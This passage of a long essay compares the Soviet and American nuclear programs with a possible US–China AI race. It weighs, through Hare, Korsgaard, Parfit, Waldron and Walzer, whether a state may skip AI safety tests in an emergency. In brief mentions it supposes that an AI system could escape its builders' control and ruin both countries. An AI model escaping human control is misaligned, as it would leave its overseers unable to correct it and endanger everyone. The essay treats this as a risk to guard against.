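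The American program began as insurance against Hitler, then became a way to defeat Japan and, for some officials, to put pressure on the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, expected to use the bomb as a political instrument. Because the factories were already running, nobody had to make the moral case again for each new purpose.

### A forecast from Chicago

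Some of the project's scientists foresaw the arms race. In *The Franck Report*, a secret report to the War Department dated June 11, 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) predicted that without an international agreement it would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

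They also explained why the obvious defenses would fail. Secrecy could not last, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. The West could not corner the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union had a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find some. A larger stockpile would not bring safety, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who did not believe in agreements, they added that if a race was inevitable, it was foolish to start it early by proving to everyone that the weapon worked.

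The timing proved very accurate. Stalin's edict came exactly two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the American one. The experience of Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, supports the point about proof. Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* reports that Khariton and his colleagues had been arguing over whether to copy the stolen American design or finish their own. The explosions ended the argument by showing that the stolen design worked. The feared sudden attack by the weaker side has not happened so far.

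Washington did not take the advice. On June 16, the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) made the milder proposal that the United States tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. In his diary the next day, Truman (1945) called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world". He also thought it good that neither Hitler's people nor Stalin's had discovered it, although Stalin was still his ally.

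### How the Soviet side justified its bomb

Stalin's best-known remarks about the bomb are all second-hand. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) quotes him as telling his advisers at Potsdam, "They simply want to raise the price", without giving a source. In Marshal Zhukov's memoirs, it is the foreign minister, Molotov, who makes the remark about the price. Another remark, that Hiroshima had shaken the world and that "the balance has been destroyed", appears in the blog post *ヒロシマ。ベリヤの核開発* (2007), apparently copied from a biography of Stalin. The memoirs broadly agree that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement and wanted to speed up his own program.

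The documents from the time are less revealing. The edict of August 20 contains no reason for wanting a bomb. The published extracts from Kurchatov's notes deal with resources, German equipment and country houses for scientists, and do not mention an American threat.

Stalin's conduct suggests that he was worried but did not expect an attack. He demobilized much of his army, and Holloway finds that Stalin expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's conclusion that the immediate threat Stalin saw "was not military, but the threat of atomic diplomacy". Stalin therefore tried to get a bomb quickly and, in the meantime, to show that nobody could intimidate him. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

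Russian institutions now describe a much more urgent danger. Kovalchuk and her coauthors at the Kurchatov Institute write that after Hiroshima it was obvious to Soviet leaders that their country would probably be the next target, and that American plans scheduled an atomic attack for 1950. Shamberg, a Soviet economist who knew some of the people involved, thinks Stalin feared a nuclear strike as well as blackmail. American officers did draft plans for atomic war with the Soviet Union, but these were contingency plans, not decisions to attack, and in mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs. The Kurchatov Institute also has an obvious interest in claiming that its founder saved the nation. Holloway's account fits Stalin's demobilization better. By Walzer's standard, Stalin had grounds for a serious national security claim in 1945 but only a weak case for a supreme emergency.

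The Soviet scientists mostly justified their work as a way to create balance. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in a 1988 article that he and his colleagues had believed their work "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". In his memoirs he also argued that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. At 89, Khariton still argued at length that Soviet weapons had preserved the peace. Chernyshev (2025), of the weapons laboratory that Khariton once led, makes the same case. Kurchatov had wondered during the war whether the project was the right thing to be doing, but mainly because a bomb seemed unlikely to be ready in time. Holloway notes that the Soviet scientists could also take comfort in the fact that the Americans had built and used the bomb first, so the real responsibility seemed to rest with them.

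Some of these statements deserve more weight than others. The physicists worked under Beria, and Khariton told Higgins that one could imagine "what pleasures would have awaited us" had the first test failed. People in that position had a strong motive to believe in the project. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who quit Beria's committee, complained to Stalin about Beria and about copying the Americans, but even he did not object to the bomb itself. Sakharov is the best witness because he still defended the work in 1988, after he had been through internal exile for criticizing the Soviet government and had nothing to gain by flattering it.

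### What the two governments did to people at home

Both programs wronged many people who were not enemies. In the Soviet Union, prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the country's first plutonium reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The authorities released very few of the miners, even after they had served their sentences, according to Holloway, as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Prisoners also built the secret weapons town of Arzamas-16. Khariton acknowledged this in a 1993 interview and indicated that it did not trouble him, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

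The plutonium plant near Chelyabinsk began operating before it had anywhere adequate to put its waste. Between 1949 and 1956, its managers discharged about 76 million cubic meters of radioactive liquid, carrying some 2.75 million curies, into the Techa River. Villagers downstream drank the water, fished in it and grazed cattle on its banks. About 124,000 people received some exposure. The government eventually moved about 7,500 of them away but kept the reason secret for decades.

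American officials also experimented on people and exposed them to radiation without their knowledge. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients, almost none of whom knew what they were receiving. The doctors wanted to know how fast the body gets rid of plutonium so that they could set exposure limits for workers. The Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it before 1948. The iodine settled on pastures and got into milk. Residents didn't learn the extent of the releases until 1986.

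One of the Hanford releases was deliberate. In December 1949, three months after the Americans detected the first Soviet test, operators processed uranium fuel that had cooled only briefly and let about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine escape. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. The government used the Soviet program as a reason to contaminate its own citizens, and it did so in secret, so no one outside could question whether the exercise was necessary.

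The Soviet record is much worse, above all because of the forced labor. But fear of the United States doesn't explain all of it. Stalin's government used prisoners to dig canals and cut timber, and it would probably have used them to build reactors even without the rush. Haste better explains the contamination of the Techa River, because managers started production without waiting for proper waste storage. On the American side, the plutonium injections did nothing to defeat Germany or Japan, and most of them took place after both had surrendered. Secrecy and official habit caused much of the harm in both countries, and the emergency made them easier to justify.

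### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, American leaders faced the kind of danger from the Soviet Union that they had once feared from Germany. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with the "super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction and could in principle be made any size. In a report on October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer, put the odds of producing one within five years at better than even. All the members present opposed an all-out effort to build it, but in the same report they asked for more fission material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield.

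They disagreed about what should happen if the Soviet Union went ahead with the super. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally, since a bomb of unlimited power might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American program would not deter the Russians from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to an invitation for other nations to pledge not to build it. They argued that the United States would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors, and could still retaliate with the bombs it had.

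Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, feared what Stalin might do if he alone had one. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue. According to participants' later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and decided within minutes that there was no choice.

Soviet scientists had been studying the idea since 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on early American concepts, and in the summer of 1949 they recommended going further. Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing. Within days of Truman's announcement he was asking for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. In Holloway's paraphrase of the covering letter, Beria argued that the weapon would be difficult and very expensive but that the Soviet Union needed it because the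 enemy would have it. This letter is the closest thing to a written emergency claim in the evidence on Soviet motives, and its reasoning is almost the same as Truman's a month earlier.

The majority on Oppenheimer's committee had been right that an American program would not deter the Soviet one. It is less clear that American restraint would have worked. Sakharov, who knew the Soviet program from the inside but not Stalin's deliberations, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued their own program. Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which nobody tried, partly allowed for this by relying on detection and retaliation rather than trust. The United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons in November 1955. By the mid-1980s the world had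 some 70,000 nuclear weapons.

China was the next country to answer an American threat with a bomb. President Eisenhower's administration hinted in 1953 that it might use atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and in late 1954 it committed to defending Taiwan while Communist forces were shelling Nationalist-held islands. In January 1955 Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build a bomb. Two months later Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet, which came too late to cause the decision but must have confirmed it. In 1956 Mao said that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want others to bully it. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its aid in 1959 and 1960. China continued alone, tested a bomb in October 1964, and announced the same day that it would never be the first to use one. Chinese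 leaders therefore have their own experience of facing a rival's monopoly and do not need to take the argument from American essays.

### How good is the mirror?

Fear of another government's monopoly on the bomb started both crash programs. Both governments gave the work priority for money and materials, and hid it from nearly everyone it would affect. They also competed for uranium. At the end of the war, Soviet scientists shipped a hundred tons of uranium oxide home from Germany, while American troops removed a thousand tons from an area due to pass to Soviet control. Groves claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. As Franck and his colleagues had predicted, Soviet prospectors found enough uranium once the search became a priority.

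The circumstances were quite different, however. The United States began its program while Germany, the most dangerous regime in Europe, was conquering its neighbors, and entered the war within months of Roosevelt's briefing. The Americans were wrong about the German bomb, which did not exist, but Germany was undoubtedly a danger. Stalin began his crash program in peacetime, with his armies in Berlin. The American bomb was real and had just destroyed two cities, but he did not expect an attack, and the United States was sending its soldiers home.

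Espionage makes the comparison even more lopsided, because the Soviet scientists copied an American design as well as responding to an American program. Khariton told Higgins that this brought the first Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, while the museum's short history estimates six months to two years.

Stalin was a dictator who had killed vast numbers of his own people and was imposing Communist governments on Eastern Europe. He could use a bomb to protect his conquests as well as his country. The New York Review of Books article reports that none of the Soviet documents Holloway saw referred to plans for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. But Western governments could not read those documents at the time, and what they could see in Poland and Czechoslovakia gave them reason to be afraid.

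### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Washington did, and the evidence for this is good. Stalin ordered the first study in 1942, when the United States was an ally and had no bomb. He had an excellent school of nuclear physicists. After the war he spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet aircraft, which fits a general plan to prepare for a war decades away. And he suspected that international control, which the two governments discussed without success in 1946, was a way to make the American monopoly permanent. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's hope that openness with Moscow could prevent a race, but finished it unconvinced.

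The evidence that American choices mattered is just as solid, but it concerns the speed of the Soviet program. Stalin's officials left the British report unused for nearly a year. They ran a laboratory of about a hundred people while the Americans employed more than a thousand times as many. They asked for a modest expansion in May 1945 and made the project the state's first priority only after Hiroshima. Beria likewise ignored a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement. Both times, Soviet leaders already had the scientific case and acted when the Americans did something public and dramatic.

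Stalin would probably have had a bomb eventually, and the American program probably did much to determine how soon. A few years' delay might have mattered. A slower Soviet program could have built waste storage before it made plutonium, and both governments would have had longer to talk, though they might well have wasted the time. Holloway finds no substantive discussion of the bomb between Moscow and Washington from Hiroshima until June 1946. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam what the weapon was, which would have eased some of the distrust between them even if it changed nothing else.

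### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the work, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because we also learn something when a policy that worked for bombs would fail for AI.

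The Soviet Union had accurate intelligence about the American project for years, but it began a crash program only after Hiroshima publicly demonstrated the bomb. If China's leaders have yet to wake up to AGI, as Aschenbrenner wrote, an American crash program or a dramatic use of its results could wake them. This is a reason to doubt that the United States can race while safely assuming that China's present restraint will last.

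The Manhattan Project's momentum is a second warning. Companies, budgets and careers would come to depend on an AI program begun in response to a Chinese threat, and people would find new uses for the program if the threat proved exaggerated. A government that is serious about its emergency claim could state in advance what evidence would end the emergency, which Roosevelt's government never did.

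The comparison is weaker on secrecy. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the Manhattan Project's leaks, expects key ideas about powerful AI to leak too, even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, which would keep rivals close behind and leave the leader little time for safety work. Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years, a new uranium industry and several hundred thousand people to build the bomb. Someone who steals the weights of a finished AI model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it. Theft could therefore close a gap in AI far faster than it did in 1949.

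The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is also evidence against the idea that whoever gets a decisive technology first will dominate everyone else. Stalin blockaded Berlin even though only the United States had atomic bombs. The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because America's early arsenal was tiny and atomic bombs do not help design better ones. AI already helps with AI research, so a lead in AI might widen as the atomic lead did not.

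The men who built the first bombs also did not expect them to act on their own. Fermi and Rabi feared the hydrogen bomb because of what governments would do with it. The builder of a superintelligence may lose control of it, and then even the winner of the race would not be safe. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would also be harder to copy today. It relied on other countries being able to detect a thermonuclear test, which is enormous and spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. A company can train and test a dangerous AI system inside an ordinary-looking data center, and a foreign government might learn of it only when somebody used it.

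## Can the same emergency permission be granted to both sides?

Truman and Beria backed the hydrogen bomb within a month of each other and for almost the same reason, which was that the other side would have one. Washington and Beijing could likewise both endorse the emergency claim about AI if it named no country. The general claim is that when a rival's AI program threatens a state's survival, that state may set aside ordinary moral limits to get ahead.

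People make four complaints about permissions like this one and often confuse them. A state that claims the permission may be making an exception for itself. The permission may stop working once both sides use it. Both sides may be in more danger after using it. And its supporters may accept it only because they imagine using it themselves and never imagine an enemy doing so. A principle can survive one of these complaints and fail another. This section examines all four using the case of the six-month safety test, which the United States and China are each deciding whether to skip.

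### Must the claimant let the rival do it too?

The English philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgments must be universalizable, so anyone who claims a permission must grant it to everyone in a relevantly similar position. Claimants can describe that position in as much detail as they like, but they can't use a proper name or the word "I". Hare's example is a man who wants to jail his debtor but owes money to somebody else. If he thinks creditors ought to jail people who don't pay, he has to think that his own creditor ought to jail him, and most people in his place would drop the principle instead.

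An American official who thinks the United States may skip the test must also think China may skip its own if an American program puts China in equal danger. These views are consistent because permission means only that the act isn't wrong, and it doesn't oblige the rival to let the act succeed. Two boxers, for example, may each try to knock the other out, and neither has to let the other do it. The emergency principle can therefore apply to both countries, provided the official still accepts it when they change places.

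If she grants the rival the same permission, she can no longer condemn the rival for using it. The day after Britain mined Norwegian waters in April 1940, Germany invaded Norway. At Nuremberg the Allies charged German leaders with planning and waging an aggressive war there, and the British military historian Basil Liddell Hart found it hard to see how Britain and France "had the face" to approve the charge. Walzer thinks it would have been better if Britain had admitted its own breach of the law. He also thinks Germany was entitled to some military response, though not to conquest. He makes a similar point about Truman, who defended Hiroshima partly by listing Japan's crimes. If Japan had destroyed an American city with an atomic bomb to shorten the war, that would have been another crime on Truman's list.

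If an American government skipped its own test and then accused China of recklessness, it would be open to Liddell Hart's question. It could still try to stop the Chinese program and argue that Beijing had misjudged the danger. But Amodei warns about China partly because he expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. A government that has claimed the emergency permission for itself can't criticize a rival in the same danger for running those risks.

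Consistency also means applying the same standard whoever the victims are. Walzer notes that many people took comfort in the fact that the cities Britain bombed were German, and asks what they would have thought if the same wager had required killing French civilians. It would have felt much harder to defend, although the French had no better claim to be spared. The official should therefore ask whether she would accept a Chinese laboratory gambling with American cities to save China. She should also consider how both gambles look to someone in Brazil, who gains nothing from either. A person could accept all this without contradiction. Hare conceded that a fanatic could pass his test, and imagined a Nazi who would agree to die himself if he turned out to be Jewish, though few officials are likely to go that far.

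A government can avoid the problem by making no moral claim. If it says only "we intend to win", it neither asks for a permission nor grants one. It can also look for a relevant difference between itself and its rival. Under Hare's rule, its principle can't name "the United States" but can refer to "a democracy". Whether such a difference is enough to justify permitting only one side is a separate dispute.

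### Can both states be ahead?

In 1785 Immanuel Kant went beyond consistency and proposed that people act only on a maxim (a plan of action together with its purpose) that they could also will as a universal law. Korsgaard (1985) argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that a maxim fails this test when universal adoption would defeat its own purpose. Kant's example is a man who gets a loan by promising to repay it, knowing he never can. His false promise works only because most people are honest. If everyone in need did the same, lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody would get a loan.

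Other readers of Kant test whether an act would become logically impossible if everyone did it. That works for breaking promises, since no promises would be left if everyone broke them, but it works poorly for violence, because killing remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's reading works better for violence because its test is whether the act would still get the agent what he wants if everyone did it.

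The emergency maxim would be something like "to protect my country from a rival's AI, I will set aside moral limits and get ahead". If both states adopt it, they can't both be ahead. The United States gains six months on China by skipping the test, as long as China runs its own. If China skips too, the gap is unchanged, and each country has taken the risk without gaining on the other. Each plan depends on the other side's restraint, which is strange because people who claim an emergency usually insist that the rival will show none.

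However, this argument rules out too much. A test that condemned a plan merely because two people couldn't both succeed at it would forbid all competition. Both players in a chess game plan to win, though only one can. Likewise, training more engineers gives a country a lead only if its rival doesn't match the effort, yet nobody thinks that training engineers is wrong.

It is better to look at what the lead is for. Korsgaard discusses a candidate who thinks of murdering a rival for a job. If everyone got jobs this way, he would soon be murdered himself and lose the job. She argues that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. The purpose of the emergency maxim is security. If both countries train more engineers, neither need be much less safe than before, but if both skip the test, each has added to the danger it wanted to escape. Sabotage fails even more plainly, because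 a state that wrecks its rival's data centers to protect a lead is willing a world in which rivals wreck data centers, and no lead would be secure there.

Korsgaard admits that much depends on how one describes the purpose, which leaves room for a narrower principle. A state could resolve to set aside a limit only if its rival has already done so, and only to avoid falling behind. If every state followed this principle correctly, none would go first and none would fall behind, so the principle would achieve its purpose. But a state may not know whether its rival has gone first, because skipped tests are hard to see from abroad.

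The narrower maxim also applies in the kind of case where Korsgaard thinks Kant's theory is least plausible, when other people have already brought evil into the situation. For example, Kant denies that one may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. A government whose rival really has abandoned its safety tests is in a somewhat similar position. The Kantian argument is therefore much stronger against the state that abandons its tests first than against the one that responds.

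### Do both states end up safer?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called a principle collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it sets for them less well than if no one had followed it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a state can lose its independence in two ways. Its rival may get far enough ahead to dominate it, or an AI system that either country built may escape control and ruin them both. If both governments keep their limits, or both set them aside, each has a 20 percent risk of being dominated. If only one sets its limits aside, its own risk of being dominated falls to 5 percent and the other's rises to 50 percent. Each program also adds to the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, by 1 percentage point if it keeps its limits and by 10 if it sets them aside. A country's chance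 of staying independent is 100 percent minus its risk of being dominated and the combined risk of catastrophe from both programs.

| | China keeps its limits | China sets them aside |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps its limits** | US 78, China 78 | US 39, China 84 |
| **United States sets them aside** | US 84, China 39 | US 60, China 60 |

The United States is safer setting its limits aside whether China keeps its own limits (an 84 percent chance of staying safe instead of 78) or abandons them (60 percent instead of 39). The same is true for China. But when both abandon their limits, each has a 60 percent chance of staying safe, compared with 78 percent if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's risk of being dominated is still 20 percent, but the risk of catastrophe has risen from 2 percent to 20. A country with no AI program also bears that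 increase and gets nothing in return.

Other figures would give the same result as long as the two sides' haste cancels out and skipping safety work adds any danger. The temptation to go first depends more on the exact figures. If a program without limits added 20 points of risk instead of 10, a state that abandoned its limits alone would have a 74 percent chance, which is worse than 78, so it would do better to wait. It would still want to follow a rival that had already started, because it would then have 40 percent instead of 29. The two sides' haste also might not cancel out. A country with many more chips might gain so much more from a race than its rival that it would be safer racing than under mutual restraint. The principle would then defeat only the weaker state's aims.

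Parfit did not think that a prisoner's dilemma refutes the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself. That theory advises one person at a time, and its advice is good in the table, where skipping the test makes the United States safer whatever China does. But Parfit thought a morality is meant to be shared, so it fails at its purpose if, by its own standards, everyone's aims suffer when everyone follows it. The table doesn't contradict a general who says only that skipping the test would be good for America. A president who says that any state in America's position may skip it, however, is proposing a morality, and has to explain why states that follow it end up less safe.

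She could reply that a permission is not a duty to race, and that if both governments decline to use it, each keeps its 78 percent. That is true, so the permission alone doesn't quite meet Parfit's definition. But survival is the aim that is supposed to justify the permission, and in the table a government always improves its chance of survival by abandoning the limits. If the permission removes the moral reason to hold back, each government is left with a reason to go ahead. The reply is even weaker for anyone who relies on Walzer. He writes that a leader in a supreme emergency "might well be required" to override innocent people's rights, so his leader may not be free to leave the permission unused.

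In Parfit's own moral examples, each of two parents can save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If both follow the ordinary view that parents should put their own children first, both children suffer the greater harm. Walzer's case for the emergency exception relies on a similar loyalty. Leaders might sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, he writes, but "they cannot sacrifice their countrymen". In the table, if both leaders act on that thought, they make both peoples less safe.

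Parfit proposed revising ordinary morality only for cases in which parents make things worse for all the children by favoring their own. He thought the revision would bind a parent when enough others would also follow it. Similarly, neither government would have to keep its limits alone and accept 39 percent. But an emergency permission that doesn't depend on what the rival would do in return for restraint leaves out something Parfit thought essential.

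### The permission in an enemy's hands

The discussion so far has assumed that each state really is in the danger it claims, but governments also make mistakes and lie. A neutral principle is one that a person can still support when people he disagrees with, including enemies, interpret and apply it. The phrase comes from the American legal scholar Herbert Wechsler, who asked in 1959 whether lawyers arguing over school segregation relied on principles they would still follow in cases where they disliked the result. Waldron develops the idea in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?* (2011), drawing on a 1974 article by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin.

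Dworkin's example was Martin Luther King and George Wallace, the governor of Alabama who defied federal authority to keep schools segregated. Both broke the law for what they said was right. King's defenders said the difference was that he broke unjust laws and Wallace broke just ones. Dworkin imagines one of them explaining that the principle lets people break laws that are unjust, not laws they merely believe are unjust. Dworkin accepted this distinction as fair, but he called the principle non-neutral because Wallace would have disagreed about which laws were just. If the principle is to guide people as they are, its supporters have to consider how Wallace will use it as well as how King will.

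An American official can argue the same way. She can say that a state may set aside moral limits only if its survival is in danger, and that America's is in danger while China's leaders are wrong to think theirs is. She may be correct, but a Chinese official can say the same thing with the names reversed, and no third party has the authority to decide between them. Hare's test requires the American official to grant the permission only to a China that really is in danger, while the neutral principle test requires her to accept what a mistaken or dishonest Chinese government would do with it.

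Waldron applies this question to a norm that would let governments kill civilians who commit or plan terrorist atrocities. Its supporters imagine using it against Osama bin Laden, and he asks them to imagine al-Qaeda using it. He then considers their own side's record. British governments denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they became leaders of Kenya and Cyprus. Albie Sachs, who later sat on South Africa's constitutional court, lost an arm and an eye in 1988 when the country's government tried to assassinate him.

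Enemy governments have pleaded necessity before. On August 4, 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law" and that Germany had to send its army through neutral Belgium. He admitted that this was wrong and promised to make it good after the war. Walzer thinks that the chancellor's argument had the right structure but that the facts did not support it. Germany risked losing Alsace-Lorraine and its African colonies, but not its existence. Walzer later defended the emergency exception in nearly the same words, writing that "necessity knows no rules". His case differs from Bethmann Hollweg's only in a judgment about the facts, and in 1914 the German government made that judgment for itself.

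An American can apply this test to the AI principle by imagining a Chinese planner who has read American essays about defeating nuclear forces and heard Washington announce that it seeks global dominance in AI. The planner concludes that the emergency permits China to skip its safety tests and wreck data centers in Virginia. An American who finds this monstrous, even if the planner is sincere, supports the emergency principle for her own side rather than as a neutral rule.

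The usual defense is that people can abuse any principle, and nobody wants to abolish self-defense just because killers sometimes plead it falsely. Waldron answers that a working legal system checks every such plea. The police investigate each killing, and a court settles the doubtful cases. Governments resist that sort of inquiry into targeted killings, partly for respectable reasons such as protecting their sources. An emergency claim about AI would be even harder to check, because the evidence would be intelligence reports and results from unreleased models, and no court could make both governments produce it.

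The AI case is easier in one respect, because a person facing a knife has no time to consult anyone, while a government deciding whether to skip a six-month test usually has weeks. Waldron allows that a review before the act might help if it could prevent abuse. If a government had time for an outside check of its evidence but refused any, everyone else would have good reason to reject its claim.

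A narrower principle would also be harder for an enemy to invoke. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense*, a 2009 thesis, contends that Walzer's argument is broad enough for terrorist groups to adopt. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, proposes a stricter exception, for cases in which an entire people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. This would exclude most of what American and Chinese writers fear from the other country. Losing influence, or even some independence, to a rival with superintelligence would not meet the condition. An enemy could still invoke the exception dishonestly, but it would have to exaggerate the threat much more.

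Strict wording may not be enough, though. *Walzer and War* (Parsons and Wilson, 2020) describes the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that a rule with carefully drawn exceptions can be better in theory but still dangerous in practice. Soldiers in combat can't apply fine distinctions reliably, so a rule without exceptions may protect more people. Officials reading alarming reports about a foreign laboratory are in less physical danger than soldiers, but they also have poor information and face pressure from people who want a particular answer.

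Some philosophers would keep the principle but not make it public. Jeff McMahan distinguishes the laws of war from what he calls the deep morality of war, the true conditions under which killing is justified, and considers whether it might be wise to keep some of those truths from lawmakers. The emergency permission might likewise be true but unfit for public use. Waldron accepts that a principle not meant for public use need not be neutral. But it is hard to see how a government could keep the permission private, because a crash program needs engineers, funders and allies, and its leaders would have to tell them why they were breaking the usual rules.

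Waldron's deepest objection is to how people derive new permissions. They take a killing that the rules already allow, identify the reason for allowing it, and extend that reason to killings that the rules forbid. He thinks this misunderstands the permission to kill enemy soldiers, which exists because centuries of fighting showed that soldiers could be brought to spare civilians but not to stop killing one another. Training and habit sustain the rule as much as argument does, and clever extensions can weaken it. Extending an exception from the bombing of cities in 1940 to an AI laboratory uses the same reasoning. The objection is strongest against sabotage that would kill people and weaker against skipping a test, because no old and widely shared taboo forbids that.

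### Breaking a rule without making one

Walzer could reply that he never offered a principle for anyone to adopt. The rules of war, he writes, make no provision for extremity, and in a supreme emergency the question is "not one of rule-making, but of rule-breaking". He has a good reason to leave the exception out of the rules, because combat always feels extreme to the people in it and a rule with an exception for extreme cases would hardly restrain them. He also saw that an enemy could claim the same permission. He rejects the idea that a more just cause gives soldiers more rights, partly because soldiers who merely believe in their cause would claim those rights too.

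In his 2020 chapter on supreme emergency, Waldron considers what would happen if enemies used the idea, and decides that Walzer is not proposing a change to the laws of war. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud, and responsibly, about what happens and what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable have failed. According to Parsons and Wilson, Waldron first considers reading the idea as a legal doctrine, a moral analysis, a claim about political communities, and an account of politicians' special duties. He finds reasons for each reading but is satisfied with none, and is left with a meditation on how far anyone can regulate war.

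If Waldron is right, Walzer is describing a breakdown of the rules, so it is a mistake to ask whether supreme emergency is a neutral principle. Lund defends Walzer partly by citing Walzer's doubts about what abstract philosophy can settle, and a reader who shares those doubts may also think it wrong to demand a formula.

Refusing to make a rule denies a government a text to cite and a legal defense, and it leaves the ordinary prohibition in place for the next case. But a list of conditions under which leaders do right to break a rule still works much like a rule. Walzer's reasons for defending the early bombing of German cities do not depend on the bombers being British, and by Hare's argument, anyone who accepts those reasons must accept them for any state in the same position.

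Leaders and officers can also learn the exception without anyone enacting it. According to the contributors' notes in *Walzer and War*, *Just and Unjust Wars* has been required reading at West Point for most of the last forty years. Chinese officers can read it too. The figures in the table stay the same whether two governments think they are following a principle or regretfully breaking one.

Waldron's reading fits AI awkwardly because it applies to restraints that once worked and have now broken down. The rule against attacking civilians had been practiced for centuries, while safety testing for advanced AI is new and the two governments have barely begun to discuss shared limits. A government that declared restraint impossible at this stage would be giving up on rules that nobody has tried yet.

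Walzer's exception differs from an ordinary permission mainly in the guilt he attaches to it. A leader who knows she will have to answer for a crime may look harder for another way, and her rival may find her slightly easier to trust. But someone has to be able to hold her to account. Britain, a democracy judging its own side after the war, did little more than deny the chief of Bomber Command a peerage. If a state gained a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the rules, no other state could hold it to account.

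## Can one side's emergency claim be better than the other's?

Under Hare's rule, an American official who wants the emergency permission for the United States alone has to name a relevant difference between her country and China. She could point to how each country is governed, which is behind, which created the danger, or what each would do with a lead. All of these matter to some degree, but they don't all favor the United States.

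### Democracy and dictatorship

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Walzer's emergency exception but gave it a different basis. Walzer is inclined to grant the exception to any people that faces destruction. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls agrees that Britain was arguably justified in bombing German cities after France fell in June 1940, but his reason is the wider danger rather than Britain's survival. He argues that Nazism threatened "incalculable moral and political evil for civilized life everywhere" and that the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake.

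Rawls allows leaders to invoke the exception on behalf of what he calls well-ordered societies. These include liberal democracies and "decent" societies, which need not be democratic but must be peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members. His example of a decent society is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that tolerates other faiths. A benevolent dictatorship may defend its territory, but it isn't well-ordered because its people have no real say in political decisions. A state that violates the human rights of a minority is an outlaw state, even if it threatens no neighbor.

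The United States meets these standards, and today's China almost certainly does not. China is a one-party state whose government detained roughly a million Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority, in camps it described as vocational training centers.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a democratic lead would be safer for everyone. He trusts free societies because they can discover their mistakes and change course, not because he assumes American values are correct. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could end this ability to change course. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Robots built to obey would do neither, so the dictatorship might never fall. A democracy with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work and press other countries to accept safety rules, as the United States did with nuclear nonproliferation.

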